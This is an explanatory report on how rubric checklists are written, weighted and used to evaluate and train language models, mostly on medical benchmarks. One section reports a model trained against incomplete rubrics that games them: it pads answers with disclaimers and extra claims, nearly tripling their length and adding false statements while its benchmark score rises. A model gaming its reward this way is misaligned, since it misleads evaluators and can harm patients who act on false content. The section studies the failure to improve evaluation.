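Another remedy is to check the answer itself instead of relying on the list. The researchers had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, turn each claim into a Google query, and decide whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 HealthBench answer pairs that the list had scored equally. GPT-4.1 extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the list had missed.

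By the same calculation, the method caught all the invented evidence and about 83% of the wrong doses, but only 61% of the wrong thresholds. It can't catch omissions, because a missing instruction leaves no claim to check. The researchers left omissions out of the test. The method therefore complements a list, which can require the missing instruction.

The main drawback is false alarms. The method also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, though some of those flags may be correct because nobody had verified that the answers were free of errors. The paper describes this figure in two ways. In the main text, it covers claims anywhere in the original answer. That would mean a rate of only about 2.5% per claim, if each of the 32 claims per answer were equally and independently likely to be flagged. In an appendix note, it covers only the original wording of the passage that the edit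 changed. If the note is right, the method flagged more than half of these passages before they were edited, and a flag is weak evidence that a claim is false.

Searching is also expensive, because every answer needs dozens of queries and verdicts. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough medical system, but could not afford to check all of the about 170 claims it produced per answer. An evaluator could save money by using search only to check doses, thresholds and citations, which lists cover worst.

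### Training against an incomplete list

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to see what a model learns from an incomplete list. They used about 12,500 medical questions with lists from RubricHub, the system that wrote the most specific lists for MedHallu. GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly reliable judge, scored the answers during training. Three stronger models then compared the trained model with the original.

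These three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the lists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the lists, on a scale of 1 to 7, and the change they found on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
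| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The model's official HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 over the same training, but judges without the lists saw a slight decline.

The likely cause is that the lists mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 items by what they check and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards content that appears in the answer, while only 8.6% goes to correctness or to leaving something out. HealthBench, which includes penalties, is less lopsided, with corresponding shares of 76.1% and 22.5%. During training, the model went from meeting 26% of the items about safety disclaimers to meeting 60%, the largest gain of any category, and its answers almost tripled in length.

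A list that misses false statements encourages padding. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting an item worth 5 points and a 20% chance of being false. If no item covers the falsehood, adding the sentence raises the score by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on average. A 10-point penalty that always caught the falsehood would subtract 2 points on average, for a net loss of 0.5. But if the list covered only a quarter of such falsehoods, the average penalty would fall to 0.5 points, and adding the sentence would raise the score by 1 point on average.

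*When Rubrics Fail* cites this study as showing that training on rubric scores makes answers more complete but less factual, which needs some qualification. As the trained model met more of the items that reward added content, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The judges were also instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which put longer answers at a disadvantage. A patient who acts on one of the extra false claims can still come to harm. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational, and they trained only once in each setting.

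A stronger judge during training reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. The overall rating on medical questions fell by 2.26 points when the judge was GPT-4o mini, the weaker of the two, and by 0.95 points when it was GPT-OSS-120B.

Shan and Shao describe the problem as overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one list instead of the quality that many possible lists would share. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes as removing some items at random at every training step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. This could stop the model from relying on a particular combination of items. But the remaining items all come from the original list, so an error that the list doesn't cover still goes unpunished.

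*RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the lists before training starts. This can add missing items, but only for faults already found. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics based on records of past failures, so that the next list covers errors nobody foresaw. Some systems keep revising their lists during training as the model's answers change. Shan and Shao warn that this can create a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. For example, if the model's answers grow longer and the system writes new items from them, those items may require the extra length.

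## Wording items and combining them into a score

A list can cover the right facts and errors and still give a misleading score, because the score also depends on how each item is worded and how the points are combined. Published writing guides largely agree on wording, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), *PRBench* and *Chasing the Tail* share several authors, and few researchers have tested how breaking a rule affects scores.

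### Five rules for wording an item

The faulty items about the Greek alphabet and the experimental approach come from *Rubricon*. Those about formatting and side AB come from *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. The last row uses the earlier question about savings of 120,000.

| Rule | Faulty item | Repaired item | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one requirement | Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters | Two items: includes the Greek alphabet; states that the Greek alphabet has 24 letters | A response with the alphabet alone is half right but gets no points |
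| Give a clear condition for passing | The response is clearly formatted to be easy to read | Uses a bullet-point list | Judges differ over what is easy to read |
| Include all the information needed | Calculates the length of side AB | Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters | The judge would have to work out the length |
| Don't rely on other items | Includes a valid experimental approach not listed above | Includes a valid experimental approach other than a survey | A judge that sees one item at a time has nothing "above" to look at |
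| Leave out what every coherent response passes | Discusses savings | Tells the user that the question gives no interest rate | Any answer to the question discusses savings |

*PRBench* has a useful test for a clear condition: most readers should agree on whether a given response meets the item. GIM's revised item, "Uses a bullet-point list", passes this test but changes what is measured. A readable table would fail it and a confusing list would pass, so the revision is only right if the user asked for bullets. Items also often leave unclear whether a response must state a point outright or may imply it. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, labels each item to show which applies.

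An item needs more detail when the judge sees less context. *Rubricon*'s judge sees only the response and one item, not the user's request. The item "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x" doesn't identify the company or the year, so a response that gave this figure for the wrong company could pass. (P/E is a company's share price divided by its earnings per share.) The repaired item names T-Mobile and 2024.

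Sometimes an item requires content that the model can't supply. If an item requires a citation but nobody knows whether a suitable study exists, a judge that checks only for a citation will pass a response that invents one and fail one in which the model admits it found none. *Rubricon* advises dropping such an item or rewording it with "or" so that the honest response also passes. The invented citation would still pass unless the judge could look it up.

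### Where the guides differ

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) excludes items that are unrealistically ambitious and items that any coherent response passes. An item can't separate responses if all of them pass it or none do. The guides disagree about how difficult items should be between these extremes.

The rule of thumb in *Chasing the Tail*, that a model should fail about half of the items, makes sense because two responses are most likely to differ on an item that the model meets half the time. If a response meets an item with probability $p$, two independent responses differ on it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.18 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. Shen and colleagues aim for harder lists, splitting any item that more than two of eight sample responses meet. If splitting continued until no such item remained,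 the average sample would fail at least three-quarters of the list. *Rubricon* sets no target. Neither target suits safety checks, such as the earlier item on the emergency number, which are worth keeping even if every model passes them.

*Rubricon* is inconsistent about items that forbid something. Its writing guide recommends items that begin with "Does not" for likely mistakes, but a later step flags many of them because a response that says nothing would pass them. That step makes exceptions for necessary safety items and items about common confusions.

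Subtracting points for an error, instead of awarding points for avoiding it, keeps a blank reply from earning credit. In *Beyond Fluency*, a response can earn at most 0 on an error item. In the earlier rubric for a kitchen burn, a response lost 4 points for recommending butter, and the positive items were worth 9. If the writer replaced the penalty with a 4-point item, "Does not recommend butter", the maximum would rise to 13. The response that recommended butter would go from 2/9 (0.22) to 6/13 (0.46), and a blank reply would go from 0 to 4/13 (0.31).

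When a judge only has to choose between two responses, writers can reword any penalty as a positive item because the difference in points stays the same. Shen and colleagues say this rewording never loses generality, but it does when an evaluator averages scores over a dataset or requires a minimum score.

In a later step, *Rubricon* also rejects the item "Labels any assumed values as assumptions", on the grounds that it rewards hedging. It prefers an item that requires the response to state the assumed value and apply it consistently. The response to the savings question that silently assumed 3% could then pass.

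### How bundled items change a score

A bundled item uses "and", "or", "all of" or "at least one of" to join several requirements that could be checked separately. Splitting a three-part bundled item worth 6 points gives three items worth 2 points each.

| Parts met | Points under "at least one of" | Points under "all of" | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
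| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under "at least one of", a response that meets one part gets 6 points before splitting and 2 after. Under "all of", a response that meets two parts gets 0 before and 4 after. Splitting therefore lowers scores in one case and raises them in the other, and it makes no difference to a response that meets none of the parts or all of them. If an item worth $P$ points has $N$ parts and the response meets $k$ of them, the change is

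$$\text{change} = P\left(\frac{k}{N} - b\right)$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response meets the bundled item and 0 otherwise.

The effect reverses for penalties because $P$ is negative. Suppose a response loses 6 points if it does at least one of three things: blames the user, dismisses the user's feelings, or offers a diagnosis. If this item is split into three 2-point penalties, a response that only offers a diagnosis loses 2 points instead of 6, so its score rises by 4. If the original penalty applied only to responses that did all three, a response that did two of them would lose nothing before the split and 4 points after.

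### Splitting the items and grading again

In September 2026, Dixit and Hosseini tested these predictions on three medical benchmarks. They split each bundled item into its parts, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge grade the same responses again, with the rest of the list unchanged. If the judge had become more lenient, scores would have risen for both kinds of bundle, so changes in opposite directions would suggest that bundling caused them.

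On HealthBench Professional, where physicians used the phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following", splitting the two kinds of item did move scores in opposite directions. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and judged the responses, splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8.4 points out of 100 on the conversations that had such items. When GPT-5.4 judged the same responses, the drop was 15.9 points. Splitting "all of" items raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that had them, which is more than the 15.9 points that the paper's abstract gives as the largest shift. The changes were smaller across the whole benchmark, with drops of 3.1 to 6.0 points and a gain of 2.7, because many conversations had no bundled item.

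The verdicts on individual parts show where the drop came from. Dixit and Hosseini's program could separate the parts of 219 "at least one of" items, and in 52 cases the response met exactly one part. Those responses earned full points for the item before splitting and only a fraction afterwards.

Dixit and Hosseini compared six models on the same 512 conversations, using two judges in turn. When every bundle was split, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but neither judge's ranking of the models changed. Rankings may still change for models that are nearly tied. In a smaller comparison with a seventh model, two models only 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge.

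The effect on LiveMedBench was in the same direction but less than one point, even on affected cases. Responses met exactly one part in only about 10% of the "at least one of" items, compared with 24% on HealthBench Professional. The test was also weaker because LiveMedBench has no standard phrases for bundles, so a program had to find them from the wording. When two models checked a sample of the program's splits, one accepted 27% and the other 73%.

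MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, tests the prediction about penalties, because 53% of its "at least one of" items are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Splitting these items raised the scores of all four models under one judge and of three under the other, by up to 1.8 points, again without changing the models' order. Only three of the eight changes were clearly larger than chance would explain.

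### When to keep a bundle

Dixit and Hosseini caution that these changes do not show the original items were wrong. They leave it to clinicians to decide which scoring better reflects the quality of a response, since "at least one of" may be what an item's author meant. Yet their recommendation that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate items is too broad.

Suppose the burn rubric gives 6 points for suggesting either acetaminophen or ibuprofen for the pain. One suitable painkiller is enough for most small burns. If this item were split into two 3-point items, a response that named one drug would get 3 points and a response that named both would get 6, so training on the rubric would encourage the model to name more drugs. Splitting the earlier item that accepts any of three Nobel Prize winners would likewise penalize a correct answer to a request for one name.

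Some "all of" items, which require several facts at once, should not be split. In *Rubricon*'s example, the question is about the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, and the item requires both the longitude and the latitude because neither is much use alone. Even GIM's example of good splitting, which separates the name of Ares from his parentage, keeps both parents, Zeus and Hera, in one item.

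A writer can decide how to group the parts of an item by asking how useful each part is to the user by itself. Parts that can replace one another belong under "at least one of", parts that are useful only together belong under "all of", and the rest should be separate items. If one part is enough but a second would help, the writer can give 4 points for at least one part and 2 more for at least two.

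Finding the bundles in a long list takes some reading, because a search for joining words such as "and" or "or" flags too many items and judge models flag too few. About 59% of LiveMedBench's items contain a joining word, but Dixit and Hosseini estimate that only 7% to 19% are real bundles. On MentalHealthBench, two judge models flagged only about 6% of the items that used the standard phrases. Bundles also score higher on some measures of list quality. When *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* merged items on purpose, their average relevance rose because each merged item touched on more of the task. A system that rewards average relevance will therefore tend to write bundles.

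### Choosing the weights

*Rubricon* labels each item critical, major or minor, worth 5, 3 and 1 points respectively. Critical items are necessary for a correct or safe response, major items are necessary for a complete one, and minor items are improvements. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has experts give each item one of three similar labels and a weight from 1 to 10. *PRBench* allows any whole-number weight from −10 to 10 except 0. Finer scales let experts express smaller differences, but require them to decide whether an item deserves 7 points or 8.

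A weighted sum can rank an unacceptable response above an acceptable one. Under *Rubricon*'s definitions, a response that fails any critical item is unacceptable, while one that fails several minor items may be fine. Suppose a list has one critical item worth 5 points, three major items worth 3 each and six minor items worth 1 each, for a total of 20. A response that fails only the critical item scores 15/20, or 0.75, while one that fails only the six minor items scores 14/20, or 0.70. To prevent this, an evaluator needs a rule in addition to the sum, such as a cap on the score of any response that fails a critical item.

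Long lists often let a response fail a core item and still score highly. *The Hitchhikers Guide* had a simulated panel of experts pick out the core items in 60 lists written by human experts. A response that failed only the core item with the least weight would keep 95% of the score on average. Length alone can produce such a figure, since each item in a list of 20 equally weighted items is worth only 5%. In some lists, the less essential items carry more weight than the core ones.

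Better weights seem to help less than better items. Shen and colleagues tried three weighting schemes on their refined lists, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the better of two responses.

| Weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
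| Adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gap between first and last is only 2.5 to 3.7 points. With all items weighted equally, replacing a list written from the prompt alone with a refined one raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.9% to 70.0%.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets weights by how certain the judge is. The researchers ask the judge about each item in six wordings and give the item less weight if the answers conflict. They calibrate the weights on about 2,000 verdicts with known answers. In their example, a user is nervous about a job interview, and one reply is warm while the other is correct but curt. Both meet the two objective items, and the judge credits each of the other three items to only one reply. It wrongly credits the curt reply with empathy, so that reply wins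 4/5 to 3/5.

Lowering the empathy item's weight would not be enough to fix this. Even with that weight at zero and the others equal, the two replies would only tie, because the method reduces the effect of a doubtful verdict without correcting it. The method also uses certainty in place of importance, but a nervous person may care more about tone than about anything the judge can check easily. Even so, Pan and colleagues report that their weights improved accuracy on five collections of response pairs. The size of such gains varies. One of the simpler certainty-based methods they tested for comparison raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% on one collection but only from 78.0% to 78.1% on another.

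### Items that overlap

Two items that check the same thing count it twice. GIM gives the example of "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob". A response that gets the victim wrong fails both, even if it identifies Larry as the killer. Changing the second item to "Larry is the killer" removes the overlap. Writers sometimes double-count on purpose, as the physicians did with the two items on emergency help in the earlier HealthBench case. Raising the weight of a single item makes the extra emphasis easier to see.

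The simplest correction is to remove or rewrite one of the items. *APTER* (2026), a system for training models with expert rubrics, has a model group the items that test the same step, then sort all the items into those to keep, modify or delete. Shen and colleagues also filter out duplicates, then adjust the weights for any overlap that remains. Their weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

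where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the results on each pair of items vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose a list has three items with equal variance. Two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The formula gives weights in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1, so the overlapping pair's share of the total falls from 67% to 60%. As the correlation approaches 1, the share falls only to 59%. Deleting one of two identical items would bring it down to 50%, so the formula is no substitute for removing duplicates.

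The theory behind this formula concerns items whose errors are correlated, but without knowing which response is better, Shen and colleagues can only measure whether the items' results are correlated. Two items may agree because both correctly recognize good responses, and the formula would reduce the weight of such items too.

Their analysis also shows how overlap limits the value of a longer list. In a simplified case where all items are equally informative and equally correlated, $m$ items are worth only

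$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The upper limit on the chance of choosing the worse response shrinks exponentially as $m_{\text{eff}}$ grows.

| Items in the list | Independent items' worth if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 2.0 |

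If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 items to 40 adds almost nothing.

### How long a list should be

List lengths vary widely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had annotators write 2 to 10 items per request, while GIM recommends 5 to 20, and most *Xpertbench* tasks have 15 to 40. The variation is partly due to differences between tasks. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, lists for everyday requests averaged 10.4 items and those for expert science problems averaged 18.0.

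A longer list covers more requirements, but it can hide a single serious fault. Suppose a judge gets each item wrong 10% of the time, independently, and all items have equal weight. The random error in the score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09/m}$ for $m$ items, which falls from 0.13 for 5 items to 0.07 for 20. But a fault that affects only one item lowers the score by 0.20 on the 5-item list and by 0.05 on the 20-item list, where the drop is smaller than the typical random error. Extra items help when they also distinguish the responses being compared, and otherwise they mostly add noise.

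*Rubricon*'s results fit this account. The paper measured how closely the generated lists' ranking of responses matched that of experts' lists, with 1 meaning an identical order.

| Stage | Average number of items | Rank correlation with experts' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Selected first draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| After adding items from other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| After adding requirements missed in the prompt | 24.6 | 0.362 |
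| After adding items for flaws in weak responses | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| After adding items for omissions in strong responses | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| After removing misleading items | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Adding the first four items made no difference, adding about six more helped, and removing about four helped again. *Rubricon* therefore recommends using the fewest items that still cover the important requirements and separate good responses from bad ones, including responses from future models.

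Another reason to keep lists short is that each item adds more judgments. *Rubricon*'s judge evaluates one item at a time, three times each, so scoring eight responses on 26.7 items takes about 640 judgments for a single task. A list of ten items would take 240.

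## How complete checklists are produced

A benchmark with a separate checklist for each task can need tens of thousands of items. Evaluators have experts write them or a model generate them, and many now combine the two.

### How experts write a list

*Xpertbench*, built by a research group at ByteDance, documents its process step by step. Its 1,346 tasks come from finance, law, education, medicine and other professions.

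1. Specialists with at least three years of practical experience pass an exam in their field and complete a trial assignment, which a senior specialist reviews.
2. Each expert submits up to three tasks from real work, with the background, the required output and a reference answer.
3. An internal panel keeps tasks that are hard for current models, typical of the profession, and clear about what counts as success.
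4. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a list from the task and the reference answer.
5. The expert who submitted the task, or another one, develops the draft into a full list and gives each item a weight and a category, such as logical coherence.
6. A second expert in the same field checks the facts, wording and weight of every item, and sends faulty items back until none remain.
7. Senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks, and the team revises or discards those with serious faults.

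Most lists have 15 to 40 items, but the average in each field is 15 to 19, so the typical list must be near the bottom of that range. At 17 items per task, the benchmark has about 23,000 items, and at least two experts have to read each one. For each task, the judge also needs an example response that experts have graded. This takes so much work that the team tested models on only 245 of the tasks.

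Starting from a model's draft saves work, but the draft may shape what the expert treats as important. Because it is based on a single reference answer, it can also turn that answer's particular choices into requirements. *Rubricon* reports this problem with a method in which a model compared responses with an expert's answer and turned the flaws it found into items. The new items tended to require the expert's own details and solution choices, which would penalize other valid answers. In *Xpertbench*, human reviewers have to catch such items. Its protocol also excludes tasks that depend on subjective preference, so it has not been tried on the requests for which checklists are hardest to write.

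### Five automatic routes

*AutoChecklist* sorts automatic methods into five types by the information they start from. Direct and contrastive methods produce a list for one input, and the other three produce a generic list for a whole dataset. The table includes an invented example of an item each method might produce for the earlier question about a kitchen burn, or for a dataset of similar questions.

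| Route | Starting information | Possible item |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The input, sometimes with a reference answer | Does the response say what to do about the burn? |
| Contrastive | The input and responses of different quality | Does the response avoid recommending butter? |
| Deductive | Dimensions of quality that people have chosen | Does the response avoid advice that could make an injury worse? |
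| Inductive | Feedback from users or reviewers | Does the response put the most urgent step first? |
| Interactive | Chosen dimensions, plus comments that people and models make while evaluating | Does the response ask how large the injury is? |

CheckEval builds its checklist deductively. It breaks broad criteria into questions, adds variations, and filters the result, as *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* outlines. Because one list serves the whole dataset, a person can review it once by hand. But such a list can rarely specify what a good answer should contain, since that changes with the input.

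In the inductive approach, *AutoChecklist* turns feedback comments into questions, merges duplicates, tests whether a model can apply each question, and searches for a set that performs well for its length. Feedback can reveal errors that no checklist writer foresaw, but only if someone notices them. For example, patients may complain about jargon but are unlikely to notice a slightly wrong dose.

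The interactive method collects think-aloud comments from people and models about a text, groups them, and turns them into questions. On 100 news summaries, scores from these checklists matched expert ratings better than CheckEval's scores did on three of four dimensions.

*AutoChecklist* tried four of these routes on 100 replies by researchers to reviews of their papers, and none was clearly best. The correlation between a reply's score and the reviewer's rating was 0.27 for the deductive list, 0.25 for direct lists, 0.22 for contrastive lists and 0.19 for the inductive list. With only 100 replies, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

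### Lists from the instruction alone or from sample responses

The simplest method is to ask a model for the checklist directly, which can take a single request. TICK prompts the model to analyze the instruction and write precise questions, using the instruction's own phrasing where appropriate, and Furuhashi and colleagues reused this prompt. The resulting checklist may do little more than repeat the instruction.

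Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, raise this objection and propose a contrastive method called "candidate-based". Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads these candidate answers, lists all the ways a response could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

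To compare this method with the direct one, the researchers used both to generate lists for all 500 InFoBench instructions. GPT-4o rated the lists without knowing which method had produced them, and the researchers rated the lists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand. In the table, a natural list follows from the instruction, and each item in an atomic list checks one thing.

| Rating (%) | By hand, instruction alone | By hand, with candidates | GPT-4o, instruction alone | GPT-4o, with candidates |
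|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

Both the researchers' ratings and GPT-4o's favor the candidate-based lists overall. The researchers preferred them by 28 wins to 19, which could be luck. GPT-4o preferred them by 256 to 203, which is less likely to be luck, but it favored the direct lists on comprehensiveness, where sample responses ought to help most. The paper describes the trends in the two sets of ratings as consistent, which isn't true for comprehensiveness. GPT-4o also found almost no bundled items in either kind of list, while the researchers found many in the direct lists, which fits the earlier finding that models overlook bundles.

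Such ratings only show whether a list looks good. As a more practical test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with each kind of list, then measured how well it followed instructions. They used IFEval, which contains format requirements that a program can check, and FollowBench, which gradually adds constraints to a request.

| Test | Before training | Lists from the instruction alone | Candidate-based lists |
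|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four measures | 77.3 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, constraints met | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| FollowBench, responses meeting every constraint | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

Candidate-based lists did better than lists from the instruction alone by 2 to 3 points on IFEval and FollowBench, and made no difference on InFoBench. Viswanathan and colleagues note that their trained models varied somewhat on IFEval, so small differences on that benchmark are probably noise. The paper gives 76.9 as the IFEval average for lists from the instruction alone, but the four scores it gives average 75.8.

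This comparison directly tests response-aware writing, but the two methods differ in more than the responses. The candidate-based method also includes a request for ways to fail, which alone might improve a list. Some candidates also came from a model of the same family and size as the one in training, so the lists probably covered mistakes the trained model tends to make and might help less in judging an unrelated model.

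*AutoChecklist* found no advantage in basing checklists on candidate responses when GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 scored the responses. On 100 pairs with a known preference, the better response scored higher 75 times with TICK's method and 70 times with the candidate-based one. A strong model may be able to anticipate the failures it would see in weak models' responses, but a difference of five pairs is too small to confirm this.

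Checklist items can still be generic when their writer has seen responses. One user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects the command of fire crews at an incident. The items for this question require the text to explain the effect, cover several ways it occurs, flow logically, contain nothing irrelevant and be concise. None names an actual effect, so the judge still has to know what dyspraxia does.

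In early training experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, a failure the checklists did not cover. Viswanathan and colleagues then added an item with the maximum weight to every list. It requires the response to answer directly, leave out off-topic material, and use a tone that suits the context. The item is surface-level and combines several requirements, but it covers an error that can occur with any instruction.

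They report computing time only for grading, not for writing the checklists. With 25 scores per item, grading the responses to their training instructions took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Using five scores per item cut this to 40 hours but made results on FollowBench less consistent.

### Learning from known preferences

Another contrastive method starts from responses that are already ranked. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, show a model a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and ask for items that explain the preference. Some items are "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements, and the rest are "principles", which describe general qualities. The same model then uses the list to choose between the two responses, and the researchers keep the list only if the model chooses the preferred one.

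The filter can let poor lists through. With only one pair of responses per prompt, a list that led to random choices would pass half the time. A list can also pass by describing an accidental feature of the preferred response, such as an unneeded table. For the science and medical prompts, the rankings came from other models, not people.

Liu and colleagues use the surviving lists to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write lists from the prompt alone. In one example, a user wants a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The list has three hard rules that repeat the request and five principles that cover qualities such as original expression and consistent tone. The judge with the list chose a response that kept to the paragraph limit, while two other judges chose a longer one that broke it. Repeating the instruction can therefore help when a judge would otherwise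 overlook part of it.

*CDRRM* (2026) adds a step before the contrast, in which a model writes a structured profile of each response, with evidence. The model then derives the items from the two profiles. A similar filter keeps only lists that reproduce the known preference.

### Borrowing from documents and earlier lists

A system can also look up material before writing a checklist. This method, called retrieval, is not among the five types in *AutoChecklist*. EvalAgent, a system from 2025, searches the web for expert advice on how to do a task and turns that advice into checklist items. This can add requirements that are missing from the prompt and unfamiliar to the model, if the advice is sound and fits the request.

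*RubricRAG* (2026) instead looks up existing lists for similar questions and shows them to the model as examples. On HealthBench, this brought the items closer to those written by physicians but also led to more redundant items. Without examples, the model wrote items that were broadly safe but often generic.

*From Cases to Criteria* (2026) describes a system that drafts a checklist and then revises it, using past checklists at both steps. For the draft, it retrieves whole checklists for similar questions, which show how several items can cover a task together. It then revises the draft using past items similar to each draft item, along with the questions they came from. Both searches combine similarity of meaning with shared words.

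Keeping the original questions in view matters because content that is correct for one question may be wrong for another, as with emergency numbers in different countries. *Rubricon* also tried showing the model expert lists from other tasks in the same dataset, but found no improvement. The paper suggests that the tasks may have differed too much, or that its long writing guide already covered what the model could have learned from the examples.

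### Splitting items again and again

The methods above usually produce a list in one pass, sometimes with a filter at the end. Shen and colleagues at Meta instead start with a list that a model wrote after seeing eight sample responses, then improve it in a loop.

1. A model splits any item that more than two of the samples meet into narrower ones.
2. The system discards items that favor responses from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over responses from GPT-4o.
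3. It also discards items that largely overlap with others.
4. The loop repeats until the system has rejected more than a set number of proposals, normally 15.

For the kitchen burn, all eight samples might meet "Gives first-aid advice". The model could then write "Tells the user to cool the burn under running water" and "Says how long to cool it", which some samples would fail.

With all items weighted equally, the loop's lists led to the right choice between two responses 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points more often than a list written in one pass from samples. Part of this gain may be luck. When GPT-4o judged 350 pairs from JudgeBench, its accuracy was 68.6% with a limit of 5 rejections, 67.4% with 10, 70.0% with 15 and 66.3% with 20. These uneven results suggest noise of a few points, and the main results use a limit of 15, which did best on this test.

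The source of the samples mattered much more. The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the same pairs, again with equal weights.

| Source of the eight samples | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 |
| No list | 55.6 |

When GPT-4o saw only its own responses, the whole procedure barely improved on judging without a checklist. Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to GPT-4o seeing another model's reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the stronger model, so its responses may have helped because they contained more correct solutions to JudgeBench's problems. The weak responses that Viswanathan and colleagues used can show which mistakes to check for, but they are less likely to supply a correct answer.

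The refined lists also worked better for training. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, its score on BiGGen Bench, a separate test of open-ended tasks, rose from 77.9 to 82.8 with refined lists and to 79.2 with lists written in one pass. Each method appears to measure progress with its own lists, so the reported reward increases, about 160% with refined lists and 10% to 20% with others, aren't comparable.

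### Rubricon's five drafts

*Rubricon*, released in October 2026, relies even more on comparing a strong model with a weak one. Its four developers work at the company Handshake AI, so they have an interest in the results of their comparisons with competing methods. In their tests, the strong model, GPT-5.1, supplies five sample responses per task, and the weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, supplies three.

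GPT-5.1 writes five separate drafts of the list, after reading its own five responses and any reference material. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then marks every draft item against all eight responses, three times each. The difference in pass rates is the item's edge:

$$\text{edge} = \text{strong model's pass rate} - \text{weak model's pass rate}$$

If four of the five strong responses and one of the three weak ones meet an item, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. *Rubricon* keeps the draft whose items have the highest average edge. The five drafts have about 103 items in total, so this choice alone takes around 2,500 judgments per task.

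The chosen draft then gains items in four ways. The examples come from a question from someone in rural Nigeria who asks whether the anesthetic lidocaine is available locally and whether to travel or use a traditional remedy.

| Step | How it finds new items | Item added in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap fill | Takes useful items from the four unused drafts | Uses simple language or explains medical terms |
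| Prompt coverage | Breaks the request into requirements and looks for any that the list lacks | None |
| Negative probing | Has a model write deliberately weak responses, then turns their overlooked faults into items | Says that an untrained person should not inject lidocaine from a pharmacy |
| Completeness probing | Has a model write a response that meets every item, then looks for what is still missing | Names a type of local facility where the user could ask |

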